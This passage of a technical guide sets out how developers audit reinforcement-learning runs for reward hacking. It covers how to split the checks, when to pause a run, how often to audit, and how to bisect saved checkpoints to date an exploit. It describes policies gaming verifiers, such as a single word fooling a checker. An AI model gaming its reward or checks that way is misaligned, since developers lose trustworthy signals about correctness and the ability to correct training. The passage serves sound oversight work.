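The size of the penalty also matters. If every passing rollout in a group is a hack, giving each a reward of 0 leaves the group with no advantages, while a reward of −1 gives the hacks negative advantages and trains the policy to avoid them. With this approach, hacking fell to near zero on LeetCode problems and in the Countdown-Code environment. Random audits with the same budget and penalty did not reduce hacking to that level and used more labels.

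### Dividing the checks

With 1,000 checks per audit, a reasonable starting point is to check 300 random rollouts, 300 of the most uncertain ones, and 400 high-reward ones from groups where few rollouts passed. No experiment has tested this split, so a developer should adjust it as results come in.

At a hacking rate of 2%, the 300 random checks should find about six hacks, and the chance of finding none is 0.2%. The random checks also test the uncertainty estimate. If 60% of hacks were in the most uncertain tenth of rollouts, the chance that none of the six would be there is only 0.4%. Finding none there is a good reason to move the uncertainty checks elsewhere. The random share should stay large enough to detect the lowest hacking rate that matters, because only random checks can reveal an exploit nobody anticipated. Uncertain rollouts still need to be checked even if they are left out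 of the update.

### When to stop a run

The developer should set the limits before training starts. Any of these findings is a good reason to pause:

- **Reward rises while trusted accuracy falls by more than chance would explain.** With 300 random checks per audit and accuracy near 70%, a drop between two audits has to be about 7 points to stand out. Testing the same held-out problems each time makes smaller drops detectable.
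- **The same exploit appears on several problems.** Even a rare one can take over, as the word "python" did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.
- **The verifier catches too few wrong answers in fresh rollouts.** At a J near zero, its rewards carry almost no information about correctness.
- **Nearly every group has identical rewards.** The run may not be causing harm, but it is teaching the policy very little.

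A change in the verifier's uncertainty should be a reason to run more checks, not to stop training. Uncertainty may rise only because the policy is trying unfamiliar methods, and it may fall because the policy has found a reliable exploit.

Audits also have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a trusted checker periodically replaced a faulty one. Using the trusted checker every 10 steps reduced a lasting plateau to a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps. Past runs are a poor guide to when hacking will begin. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that its onset varied substantially even between repeated runs of the same recipe. Automatic checks can run at every step, and expert checks at longer intervals.

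After pausing training, the developer needs to find out when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an auditing agent that first searches the whole run for a suspicious pattern, then narrows down the interval in which it emerged. Comparing only the first and last versions of the policy can reveal a shortcut but not when it started. The agent succeeded mostly on hacks with visible patterns in wording or structure, so subtler ones may need expert review.

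A binary search over 50 saved versions takes about six audits to find when the exploit began. The search can give the wrong date if hacking appears, recedes and returns, as it did in Wu and Tang's experiments, so a few earlier versions are worth checking too. Once the repaired verifier has passed the original audit with the new exploit added to the test set, training can resume from a version that predates the exploit.
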